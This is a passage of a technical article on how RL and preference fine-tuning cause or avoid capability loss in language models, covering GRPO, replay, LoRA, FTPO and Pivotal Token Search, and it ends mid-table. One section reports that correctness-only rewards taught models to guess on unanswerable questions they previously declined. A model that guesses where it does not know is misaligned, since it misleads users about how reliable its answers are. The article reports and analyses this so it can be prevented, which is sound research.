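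A small example shows why on-policy training tends to stay close to the original model. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.50 and three different correct answers with probabilities 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Reinforcing whichever correct answers the model samples ideally changes their probabilities to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The new distribution's divergence from the original is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. Training on a supervised dataset that always uses the rarest correct answer gives the same perfect accuracy but a divergence of $-\log 0.05$, or 3.00. Shenfeld and his co-authors prove that policy gradients converge to the closest perfect solution, but the proof relies on assumptions about the set of possible models that neural networks do not generally satisfy.

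### Why the data must stay fresh

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction-following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle solved by writing an equation that reaches a target number. They then tested it on the other two tasks, on competition mathematics and on two safety datasets. The supervised responses came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each cell below gives the gain on the trained task followed by the average drop on the others, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

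| Model and method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
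| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Models trained with REINFORCE sometimes learned little, which could partly explain why they forgot little. This does not explain the GRPO result on Countdown, where Llama gained 60 points and had no average loss on other tasks.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction of the KL divergence, this time measured against an ideal model $\pi^*$ for the new task. Supervised fine-tuning minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is large if the model gives low probability to any response the ideal model often writes. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is large if the model often writes something the ideal model would not. Researchers usually expect the first objective to spread probability widely and so preserve old behaviour, and the second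 to abandon it.

Their simulations show when this expectation fails. They represent old knowledge and the new task as two separate humps in a probability distribution. When the model could form only one hump, it had to move that hump away from the old knowledge to learn the new task. By the time it had mostly learned the task, it had lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old hump under the supervised objective and 0.70 under the reinforcement objective. When the model already had two humps, training with the reinforcement objective moved the spare one to the new task and left the old one largely intact. Training with the supervised objective shifted probability away from the old hump, and the model lost 0.12 of the overlap.

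A large language model is presumably closer to the second case, but the explanation is incomplete because the formula for $\pi^*$ requires a KL penalty, and in most of their experiments GRPO retained old abilities about as well without one.

Fine-tuning on correct responses that the model had sampled before training began still caused severe forgetting. Sampling new responses at the start of each epoch reduced the forgetting to little or none, while target accuracy matched or exceeded that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. These experiments did not include DPO, but if the same holds for preference pairs, sampling them once from the starting model would give DPO limited protection against forgetting.

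### Where the KL link weakens

A low KL divergence on the new task suggests little forgetting but doesn't guarantee it. Across two small models, three tasks and three training methods, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. GRPO had both the lower divergence and the smaller loss in every setting, but the size of the divergence predicted the loss poorly across settings. One Qwen model had a divergence of 3.0 after fine-tuning on its own MMLU answers and lost 14.0 points on other tasks, while a Llama model had a divergence of 70.6 after GRPO on Countdown and lost nothing.

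*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) gives a weaker counterexample. On one dataset, higher divergence went with more forgetting, but on a biomedical dataset, divergence was often negatively correlated with the loss of instruction-following. Each correlation was based on six models.

The mixed results have a theoretical explanation. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves an upper limit on how far performance on an old task can fall, and the limit depends on the KL divergence measured on that old task's prompts. Divergence on the new task's prompts approximates this quantity well only when the two sets of prompts are similar. Developers use the new-task divergence because nobody can list every old task of a general-purpose model.

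Later training can also erode abilities that a model learned through GRPO. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to make models of several sizes safer, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K with a range of settings. Safety and helpfulness both fell as the divergence grew, and helpfulness dropped sharply at about 0.3 per token. The larger models lost less, but Shenfeld and colleagues found much the same trade-off under supervised fine-tuning at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so size may not always help.

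### Losses that do occur

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, on visual reasoning problems using GRPO with no KL penalty. Its score on LISA, which tests whether a model can mark out the object a question refers to, fell from 65.13 to 57.58. Its scores rose on seven of the other eight tests and fell by about a point on the eighth, which covers reading text in images. The loss was therefore largely confined to one skill, although the paper describes it as significant forgetting of general abilities. Some of the gains were in skills other than reasoning, such as answering questions about photographs taken by blind people (VizWiz), where accuracy rose from 50.82 to 62.45.

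The paper also compares published reasoning models with the models they came from, and the reasoning models generally do worse on perception. These comparisons are harder to interpret because the developers used different data and training stages. Some of the losses may also come from answers in the wrong format. One published model scored 0.00 on AI2D, a multiple-choice test about diagrams where random guessing would earn some points.

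Reinforcement learning can also remove a useful behaviour by never rewarding it. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems and then gave them questions with no answer, such as word problems with a key number missing. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply to 30 per cent of the unanswerable questions in one test before training and 8 per cent after. The other three models almost never declined on that test after training.

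Shi and co-authors used PPO, but the cause they propose would apply equally to GRPO. All the training problems had answers, so a refusal always scored 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess occasionally scored 1. Suppose a GRPO group contains one lucky guess, four wrong answers and three refusals. The lucky guess has an advantage of +2.65, and each refusal has −0.38. Dividing the credit more finely within each response would not remove this incentive, because the scores favour guessing.

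Forgetting can be more severe when a model learns narrow tasks one after another. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model trained with GRPO on successive groups of image classes had an average forgetting score of 20.0 points. In object detection, the score was 6.7 points, or 13.1 if the model answered without reasoning first. These figures measure the loss of recently learned skills, which may be easier to lose than abilities from pretraining.

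A small set of standard tests can miss such losses. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) measured reasoning, robustness, default behaviour and instruction-following on 28 benchmarks. One 80-billion-parameter model improved slightly on MMLU-Pro and IFEval after further training on legal data, but its score for robustness across languages fell by 16.4 per cent. The study covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO but not GRPO. The GRPO experiments above used far fewer tests, so they could have missed similar losses.

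### Replay

Phan and colleagues tested replay on the visual reasoning model by mixing perception tasks and ordinary supervised examples into the training data. The table compares training on reasoning alone with three forms of replay. RECAP, their own method, also adjusts the weight of each objective during training.

| Test | Original | Reasoning only | Equal replay | Equal replay with KL penalty | RECAP |
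|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | 65.13 | 57.58 | 65.18 | 65.08 | 67.24 |
| OCRBench v2 (text in images) | 39.49 | 38.55 | 38.06 | 39.56 | 39.72 |
| VizWiz | 50.82 | 62.45 | 54.05 | 53.12 | 61.97 |
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 25.55 | 33.87 | 31.91 | 29.59 | 34.15 |
| MathVerse (visual mathematics) | 26.29 | 40.74 | 36.07 | 33.98 | 40.83 |

Equal replay, which samples evenly from every data source, recovered all the performance lost on LISA. The replay data included RefCOCO, in which a model locates the object that a phrase describes, so the model was training on a skill close to the one it had lost. Replay did not help with reading text in images, although it included examples of that too, and it reduced the gains in reasoning.

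RECAP avoids most of this cost. For each objective $k$, it calculates $c_k$, the average loss over an earlier window of training divided by the average over the latest window, and $i_k$, a measure of how much the loss fluctuates. With $K$ objectives, the weight is

$$\lambda_k = \frac{K e^{(c_k + i_k)/T}}{e^{(c_1 + i_1)/T} + \dots + e^{(c_K + i_K)/T}}$$

An objective whose loss is still falling or fluctuating gets more weight than one whose loss has levelled off. The temperature $T$, 5 by default, controls how much more. Late in training, when $c$ was close to 1 for most objectives, $i$ was about 0.3 for the reasoning reward and near 0 for the format reward, so the formula gave reasoning only about 6 per cent more weight. That difference is small given the gain of nearly five points on MathVerse, although the weights can differ more early in training.

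Shi and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for declining to answer them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined 85 per cent of the unanswerable questions in the test where standard training had lowered its refusal rate to 8 per cent. Its GSM8K accuracy was 85 per cent, compared with 90 per cent after standard training. A smaller mathematics model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30 per cent of the data.

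The new behaviour carried over to factual questions, where the same 7-billion-parameter model declined 99 per cent of the unanswerable ones. But all the answerable questions in the evaluation were mathematical, so the results do not show whether the model also started declining factual questions it could have answered.

In the simplified model of *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), supervised training on new data alone eventually removes all probability from old behaviour. If replayed old data makes up a tenth of the training data, a tenth of the probability stays on the old behaviour. Reinforcement learning does not need replay to keep the old behaviour in that model, because its target already includes that behaviour. A reward for correct mathematics provides no such target for refusals or object recognition, but replay can provide one.

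During reinforcement learning, a model can get worse at newly learned skills as well as old ones. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) examines problems that a model masters and then declines on within a single run, and its method specifically replays those problems.

### Rewards, penalties and training length

Training on a narrow task does not always cause a broad loss. *Typhoon-S* (2026), a project on language models for Thai, trained models with GRPO on one question-answering dataset at a time. It found no broad decline in chat, knowledge, mathematics, coding or tool use, and one of these models had the highest overall average in the comparison. The refusal experiment suggests that a more specific danger than narrow data is a reward that favours an alternative over an existing behaviour.

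A missing KL penalty doesn't necessarily mean that a model will forget much. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty and saw very little forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off between learning and forgetting in GRPO with and without the penalty, except in Llama models trained on IFEval. In the replay experiment by Phan and colleagues, adding a penalty preserved the ability to read text in images but lowered the reasoning scores. They did not test the penalty without replay, so its effect on the original capability loss is unknown.

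Long training gives capability losses more time to build up. The visual reasoning model fell behind the original on perception after about 100 iterations. But the runs by Chen and colleagues lasted roughly 190 to 310 updates, judging by their data and batch sizes, and mostly showed no loss, so the number of updates cannot be the whole explanation. How much the model has to change may matter more. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

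### Low-rank adapters

Developers can also limit which weights training may change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}AB$$

If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $A$ is $m \times r$ and $B$ is $r \times n$. The rank $r$ is small, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 16 means training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) explains the premise that the changes a model needs during fine-tuning have a simple structure that a low rank can capture.

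LoRA restricts how the weights can change, but it doesn't limit training to particular tokens. The adapted matrix processes every token, and the loss still covers every position in the response. LoRA therefore offers a way to protect capabilities without identifying which tokens were responsible for the reward.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning in Qwen3 models trained on mathematics. Verma tested the models on AIME in "thinking mode", in which they write out long reasoning before answering.

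| Model | Training | Steps | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | none | – | 0.458 |
| 14B | reinforcement learning, all weights | 200 | 0.222 |
| 14B | reinforcement learning, LoRA | 100 | 0.467 |
| 14B | distillation from another model | 200 | 0.475 |
| 32B | reinforcement learning, LoRA | 100 | 0.525 |

Full fine-tuning halved the score, although it raised single-attempt accuracy on problems from the training distribution by 2.1 points. The drop is much larger than the variation between repeated evaluations of the same checkpoint. But that variation doesn't include differences between training runs, so another full fine-tuning run might lose more or less.

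Verma acknowledges that the comparison changes more than one thing, since the 32-billion-parameter model is larger and distillation has a different objective. The two 14-billion-parameter reinforcement learning runs also differ, because the LoRA run stopped after half as many steps and used a compressed 4-bit model. Verma attributes the loss to the input and output layers, which full fine-tuning changed and LoRA did not. A run that froze only those layers could test this explanation, but Verma does not report one.

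Controlled evidence that LoRA reduces forgetting comes from supervised training. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older text-classification model, on several tasks in turn. Average forgetting was 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA, but LoRA's final average accuracy was lower, at 59.5 per cent compared with 64.5. The accuracy loss can be smaller in reinforcement learning. *SRPO* (2026), which trains models using reflections on their own attempts, reports that LoRA reached 97.8 per cent of full fine-tuning's accuracy on AIME 2024.

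LoRA does not always prevent severe losses. The DPO-style training on company filings described earlier used LoRA, and accuracy on the routing task still fell by 30 points.

Verma also measured how much full fine-tuning changed the log-probability of each of 2,048 tokens from the original model's answers to mathematics problems. The 5 per cent of tokens where the original model was most uncertain accounted for half of the total change, and the most uncertain half accounted for 99.8 per cent. Training with the same advantage on every token had therefore changed the model mainly at a small number of positions, yet the model lost half its AIME score. The measurement covers only the first 64 tokens of each answer, so the changes may have been more widespread in the long reasoning that AIME requires.

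## Training on a single token position

The most localised preference methods train on only one token position in each example. They have to find that position first, so they suit faults with an identifiable start, such as a stock phrase or a repetition loop.

Targeting individual tokens is older than DPO. In 2019, Welleck and colleagues introduced unlikelihood training to reduce repetition. It adds a penalty to the ordinary language-modelling loss at each position:

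$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log p(x_t) - \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\left(1 - p(c)\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the actual next token, $p$ is a token's probability given the text so far, $C_t$ is the set of tokens to discourage, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a baseline version in which $C_t$ contains every earlier token except $x_t$. Before weighting by $\alpha$, the penalty is 0.69 for a token with probability 0.5 but only 0.01 for a token with probability 0.01, so it mainly discourages repeats that the model is likely to produce. But it also discourages harmless words such as "the", and it doesn't specify what should replace a discouraged token. Later methods choose the position more carefully and specify the replacements.

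### Finding where a phrase begins

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) introduces Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) to stop models overusing particular words and phrases. In 2,000 pieces of creative writing by Gemma-3-12B, for example, the name "Elara" appeared 85,513 times as often as in human text.

The obvious remedy is to forbid certain tokens, but many words share their first token. "Catatonic", for example, may begin with the token "cat", so banning that token also blocks every other word that starts with it. The sampler that Paech and colleagues built waits until a whole banned phrase has appeared. It then returns to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. The new probability is

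$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \times 10^{-10s}$$

where $s$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the ban. A filter called min-p then removes any candidate whose probability is less than a set fraction of the leading candidate's.

The filter lets a banned word through when there is no good alternative. Suppose "tapestry" is banned and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. The model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next most probable word, "Mural", 0.0005. With $s$ at 0.2, the probability of "Tapestry" drops to 0.0099. "Mural" is still about 5 per cent as probable, so a filter set at 10 per cent removes it, and the model writes "Tapestry" again. The sampler then ignores the banned word at that position to avoid an endless loop.

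At full strength, the sampler removed every banned phrase without lowering the quality of the writing, but it cut generation speed by 69 per cent with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96 per cent with 8,000. FTPO trains the same change into the model, which avoids the slowdown.

Each time the sampler backtracks, it produces a training example containing the prompt, the unfinished response, one rejected token that would have started the banned phrase, and several chosen tokens that passed the filter. After "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara" and the chosen ones "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". In the published configuration for Gemma, each example needs at least four chosen tokens, and the pipeline discards many examples for the most common phrases so that they do not dominate training.

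The rejected token can be harmless in itself. When the banned phrase is "voice barely above a whisper", training lowers the probability of "voice" at that point, even though "voice" could have led to a good sentence.

### The three parts of the FTPO loss

The first part of the loss raises the chosen tokens above the rejected one. Let $d_c = z_c - z_r$ be the gap between the logit of a chosen token $c$ and that of the rejected token $r$, and let $\mu$ be the gap that training aims for. Then

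$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_c w_c \log\left(1 + e^{\mu - d_c}\right)}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad w_c = \frac{\mu - d_c}{\mu} \text{, limited to between 0 and 1}$$

Paech and colleagues call $\mu$ a margin. Unlike DPO's margin, it applies to the current logits and does not involve the reference model. A chosen token's weight $w_c$ falls to zero once the token leads the rejected token by $\mu$. When all the weights are zero, this part of the loss has no effect.

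The other two parts hold the logits near their values in the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \max\left(|z_j - z_j^{\text{ref}}| - \tau,\ 0\right)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{other}} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} \left(z_j - z_j^{\text{ref}}\right)^2$$

The set $T$ contains the chosen and rejected tokens, which can each move by $\tau$ without penalty. The set $N$ contains the rest of the vocabulary, which has no such allowance. By default, $\mu = 2$, $\tau = 0.5$, and the total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{other}}$.

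As an example with invented numbers, suppose the model can write only four names after "Princess", and training moves their logits as follows:

| Name | Role | Logit at start | Logit midway | Logit at switch-off | Probability at start | Probability at switch-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | rejected | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.644 | 0.044 |
| Nadia | chosen | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 0.237 | 0.589 |
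| Freya | chosen | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 0.087 | 0.323 |
| Anna | neither | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.032 | 0.044 |

At the start, Nadia trails Elara by 1 and Freya trails her by 2. Both have a weight of 1, and the preference loss is 3.53. Midway, Nadia leads Elara by 1 and Freya is level with her, so Nadia's weight is 0.5, Freya's is 1, and the loss is 1.86. At the end, Nadia leads by 2.6 and Freya by 2.0, so both weights are zero and the preference signal stops.

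Only the penalties for moving away from the reference remain. The logit for "Elara" has moved by 3.0, which is 2.5 more than its allowance, and the weighted penalty on the three target tokens is 0.11. These penalties pull the logits gently back towards the reference. If a lead falls below 2 again, the preference signal resumes, so the logits should settle near the target gap.

The row for "Anna" shows why FTPO measures change in logits. The token's logit has not moved, but its probability has risen from 0.032 to 0.044 because the softmax denominator is smaller. A penalty based on KL divergence would change the logit in response to that rise, whereas FTPO's penalty would not.

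DPO behaves differently on the same example. If Nadia is the chosen token and Elara the rejected one, both follow the same text, so the softmax denominators cancel and DPO's margin is the change in the gap between their logits. By the last state, that change is 3.6. DPO would still push the two logits apart 82 per cent as hard as at the start with beta at 0.1, but only 5 per cent as hard with beta at 1. Its loss also has no term that would hold Freya's or Anna's logit in place.

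FTPO's penalties apply only at the trained position, and the model uses the same parameters for all text, so an update made in the middle of a story can still affect its answer to a mathematics problem.

### FTPO compared with DPO

Paech and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B with both methods on lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 banned patterns. Both used LoRA on the last five layers and the output layer, and training stopped when the model favoured the chosen tokens in 85 per cent of examples. DPO's beta was 0.1. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the long-form test, a story of about 30,000 tokens, and GPT-5 scored shorter pieces for writing quality. Suppression is the percentage reduction in banned patterns.

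| Training | Suppression | MMLU | GSM8K | Long-form writing | Writing quality | Vocabulary diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.590 | 0.888 | 51.3 | 67.8 | 100.0 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92.4 | 0.559 | 0.876 | 47.5 | 68.9 | 101.1 |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90.2 | 0.565 | 0.880 | 49.4 | 67.3 | 97.7 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83.4 | 0.592 | 0.889 | 52.3 | 67.5 | 95.1 |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82.0 | 0.541 | 0.847 | 36.6 | 63.0 | 91.0 |
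| DPO, 4,000 | 80.6 | 0.549 | 0.861 | 34.8 | 58.2 | 81.9 |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81.4 | 0.571 | 0.864 | 26.9 | 54.6 | 73.9 |

FTPO did better than DPO on every measure at every list size. With 8,000 patterns, FTPO preserved the model's scores on both standard tests and slightly raised its long-form score, which DPO nearly halved. But with 2,000 patterns, FTPO lowered the MMLU score by 3.1 points, more than DPO did with 8,000.

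MMLU was a poor guide to the damage from DPO. A developer who checked only the standard tests would have picked the model with the worst long-form writing. As the list grew from 2,000 to 8,000 patterns, the DPO model's MMLU score rose by 3 points while its long-form score dropped by almost 10.

FTPO also left other models' standard benchmark scores nearly unchanged. In Mistral-Small, it suppressed 89 per cent of 1,000 patterns and lowered the MMLU score by 0.1 points. Llama-3.3-70B was more prone to repetition and other faults after preference training, so Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer, and suppression reached only 66 per cent. They report no DPO results for these two models, so the evidence that FTPO beats DPO comes from Gemma alone.

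This comparison gives little evidence about whether training on single tokens is safer than training on whole responses. DPO used the same single-token examples as FTPO, and there was no whole-response run, so the experiment only compares two loss functions at the same positions. The DPO result is a warning about localised updates, because it shows that a model can lose nearly half its long-form score even when every training example covers only one token position.

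FTPO's better results must come from the features that distinguish it from DPO, and tests of two of these features support this. Paech and colleagues changed one setting at a time and trained Gemma on 10,000 examples until it favoured the chosen tokens in 95 per cent of them. To disable the switch-off, they raised the target gap from 2 to 16. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the average fall in the rejected token's logit relative to those of the tokens outside the target set. This relative fall is more informative than the raw one because shifting all the logits equally changes no probabilities.

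| Setting | Writing quality | Suppression | Relative fall in rejected logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong penalty on target tokens | 69.7 | 55.9 | 1.6 |
| Default | 67.9 | 84.5 | 3.7 |
| No penalty on target tokens | 39.7 | 94.5 | 5.1 |
| No switch-off | 19.6 | 98.2 | 6.7 |

Without the switch-off, the model ended up repeating single words. All four runs trained on one position per example, so the choice of position cannot explain the range from 69.7 to 19.6. Writing quality fell and suppression rose as the rejected tokens were pushed further down. Four runs are few, but they suggest that the size of the change matters a great deal even when the update is as localised as possible. The run with the strong penalty never reached the 95 per cent target, so it scored well on writing partly because it had learned less.

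DPO's poor results also depend on its settings. In a test with 1,000 patterns, raising beta from 0.1 to 1 kept the loss of writing quality below 1 per cent, which is consistent with the calculation for Nadia and Elara. At the higher setting, DPO suppressed 74.7 per cent of the patterns, compared with 94.4 per cent for FTPO on the same data, so FTPO still had an advantage in suppression but no longer in writing quality.

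FTPO also raises several alternatives in each example, while DPO raises only one, and FTPO restrains the rest of the vocabulary. Paech and colleagues did not remove either feature separately, so the contribution of each is unknown.

### Pivotal Token Search

A list of banned phrases makes the position to train on easy to find, but in a mathematical solution the decisive token may look like any other. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method for finding such tokens. Microsoft used the method to train Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model.

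Pivotal Token Search measures how each part of a solution changes the chance of a correct answer. The developers estimate that chance at a given point by having the model finish the solution many times from there and counting the correct results. A checker compares mathematical answers with the known solution or runs tests on code. If 31 of 100 completions are correct before a token and 60 of 100 are correct after it, the token raises the chance of success by 0.29. A token is pivotal if it changes the chance by more than a threshold, 0.2 in the report's main illustration.

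That illustration uses a competition problem that GPT-4o solves 31 per cent of the time. The word "negative" makes success much more likely, and a later token, "(a)", makes it less likely again. The model gave "(a)" a probability of only 0.12. If this solution turned out to be correct and were used as the chosen response in whole-response DPO, training would strongly raise the probability of the unhelpful "(a)", because improbable tokens have large gradients. Many other improbable tokens that do not affect the answer would add noise.

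Testing every position would take a lot of computation, so the search is recursive. It compares the chance of success at the start and end of a stretch of text. If the difference is below the threshold, it abandons the stretch. Otherwise, it splits the stretch in two and repeats the comparison on each part, down to single tokens. For a 64-token solution with one pivotal token, halving each time requires estimates at 8 points instead of 65.

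The shortcut can miss tokens whose effects cancel. If one token raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8 and another soon lowers it to 0.35, the chance changes by only 0.05 across the stretch that contains both, so the search skips it. The search finds every pivotal token only if the chance of success moves in nearly one direction throughout. The developers restricted the search to questions the model solved between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare in very easy or very hard ones.

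The estimates are noisy. *Cliff Tokens* (2026), a study of tokens that sharply reduce the chance of success, replaces the fixed threshold with a statistical test. With 64 completions at each point, the usual form of this test requires a drop of about 0.15 when the chance of success is near 0.5, but only about 0.06 when it is near 0.95. A fixed threshold of 0.1 would accept too many chance fluctuations near 0.5 and miss real drops near 0.95. At a 95 per cent confidence level, the test could still flag around 25 positions by chance in a 500-token solution.

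Each pivotal position yields a preference pair for ordinary DPO. The prompt is the question plus the solution up to that position, the chosen response is a single token that raises the chance of success, and the rejected response is a single token that lowers it. The rejected token isn't necessarily a mistake. In one example, the model can cross-multiply or multiply both sides by the denominators separately. Both methods are valid, but this model is more reliable with cross-multiplication. Training on these pairs therefore steers the model towards approaches that work for it, and the same pairs may not suit a different model.

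The developers trained Phi-4 on about 250,000 single-token pairs, of which more than half came from multiple-choice questions and most of the rest from mathematics and code. They then ran a second stage of DPO on about 850,000 pairs of whole responses judged by GPT-4o. They also tried the second stage without the first.

| Test | Before DPO | Single-token pairs only | Whole responses only | Both stages |
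|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 82.8 | 84.8 | 84.2 | 84.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.9 | 70.0 | 67.2 | 70.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| HumanEval | 79.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| MGSM (multilingual arithmetic) | 80.8 | 80.8 | 81.5 | 80.6 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |
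| ArenaHard (chat, judged by GPT-4) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |

Single-token training had its clearest advantage on MATH, where it gained 3.4 points, compared with 0.5 for whole-response training. The two were almost equal on HumanEval, and whole-response training did better in chat. Using both was best on most tests, so Abdin and colleagues regard the two kinds of data as complementary.

Single-token training raised the DROP score by 3.3 points, while whole-response training lowered it by 11. This difference may overstate the case for localised updates, because Abdin and colleagues do not think the reported DROP score accurately reflects the model's performance, and they suspect the scoring method. Training on single tokens first also did not prevent most of the fall, since the score after both stages was 75.5. On IFEval, single-token and whole-response training each lowered the score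 by 3.2 points. Both stages included a small amount of data on safety and on declining to answer, which could have contributed to this loss.

This experiment uses DPO for both single tokens and whole responses, unlike the FTPO experiment, but the two stages differ in almost everything else. The single-token data had fewer pairs, different questions and labels based on correct answers. The whole-response data included text written by GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, and its labels reflected style and detail as well as accuracy. Any of these differences could explain the gap on MATH or DROP. Whole-response DPO alone raised seven of the nine scores in the table, so it did not cause a general loss of capability.

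Training on single-token pairs also raised the chat score by nearly 10 points, even though almost all of those pairs came from questions with checkable answers. An update confined to one position in each example can therefore affect a model's behaviour well beyond that kind of example.

Other developers have since released open versions of the method. *Introducing Pivotal Token Search (PTS)* provides code and ready-made preference pairs. It also uses pivotal tokens to derive steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal activity as it generates text, without changing its weights.

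### Breaking repetition loops

Repetition loops are a natural target for single-token training because they have a fairly clear starting point. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026, written mainly by Paech) applied FTPO to reasoning models that repeat a passage until they run out of space. The method looks for text that repeats at least four times over at least 60 characters. It treats the first token of the first repeat as the rejected token and up to 20 plausible alternatives as the chosen ones.

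After FTPO training, the share of looping responses to difficult mathematics and coding prompts fell from 10.2 to 1.4 per cent in an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B. In Qwen3.5-4B, tested with the model always choosing its most probable token, the share fell from 22.9 to 1 per cent. Scores on other tests also rose. Liquid AI attributes these gains entirely to the reduction in looping, since the training examples contain no new mathematics or code. That is plausible for a model that had been failing to finish its answers, but the post does not compare FTPO with any other training method.

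Many of the tokens that started loops were ordinary words. "The" accounted for 11.4 per cent of them, and others included "So" and "Wait", which can mark a useful change of direction. Suppressing these too heavily made reasoning worse, so the developers limited how often each one appeared in the training data. They usually stopped training when the chosen tokens were ahead in only 35 per cent of examples, compared with 85 per cent in the earlier work on phrases, because longer training tended to damage the model and often created new loops. Even successful training could expose loops that began with other tokens, which sometimes required a second round of training.

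Lee and colleagues studied loops in pruned models, which have some of their weights removed to save memory and computation. Pruning made loops more common. When the models always chose the most probable token, 26.6 per cent of the original Llama model's outputs were repetitive, compared with 63.1 per cent after part of each layer was pruned and the model was fine-tuned further.

An experiment on the original model suggests that a few tokens can determine whether it gets stuck in a loop. Lee and colleagues found the start of each loop, replaced two tokens there with other likely ones, and let the model continue. The share of repetitive outputs fell from 26.6 to 10.8 per cent when the model took the most probable token at each step, and from 5.9 to 0.7 per cent when it sampled at random. The second result is weaker evidence, because a model that samples at random might have avoided some loops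 on a second attempt even without the replacements. The experiment had no control that replaced two tokens elsewhere.

Training that makes plausible ways out of a loop slightly more probable can prevent most long repetitions, because a loop has to continue at every step to become long. If each step has a 95 per cent chance of continuing the loop, the chance of staying in it for 50 steps is about 8 per cent. At 90 per cent per step, it is about 0.5 per cent.

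Lee and colleagues' method, RePAIR, builds a preference pair around the start of each loop. The pruned model's repetitive text is the rejected continuation. The original model then continues from the same point, and its text, if free of loops, is the chosen one. The loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RePAIR}} = \max\left(0,\ \mu + \ell^{+} - \ell^{-}\right)$$

where $\ell^{+}$ is minus the average log-probability per token of the chosen continuation, $\ell^{-}$ is the same for the rejected one, and $\mu$ is again a target gap. The loss is zero once the chosen continuation leads by $\mu$, so RePAIR has a switch-off like FTPO's.

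The paper compares RePAIR with DPO on the same preference pairs, using a pruned Llama-3.1-8B, and presents the result as a test of token-level against sequence-level training. It adds each method to the same ordinary fine-tuning baseline. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts real text, and the last two columns give the percentage of three-token and six-token sequences that repeat an earlier one. Lower is better in every column.

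| Training | Perplexity | Repeated three-token sequences | Repeated six-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
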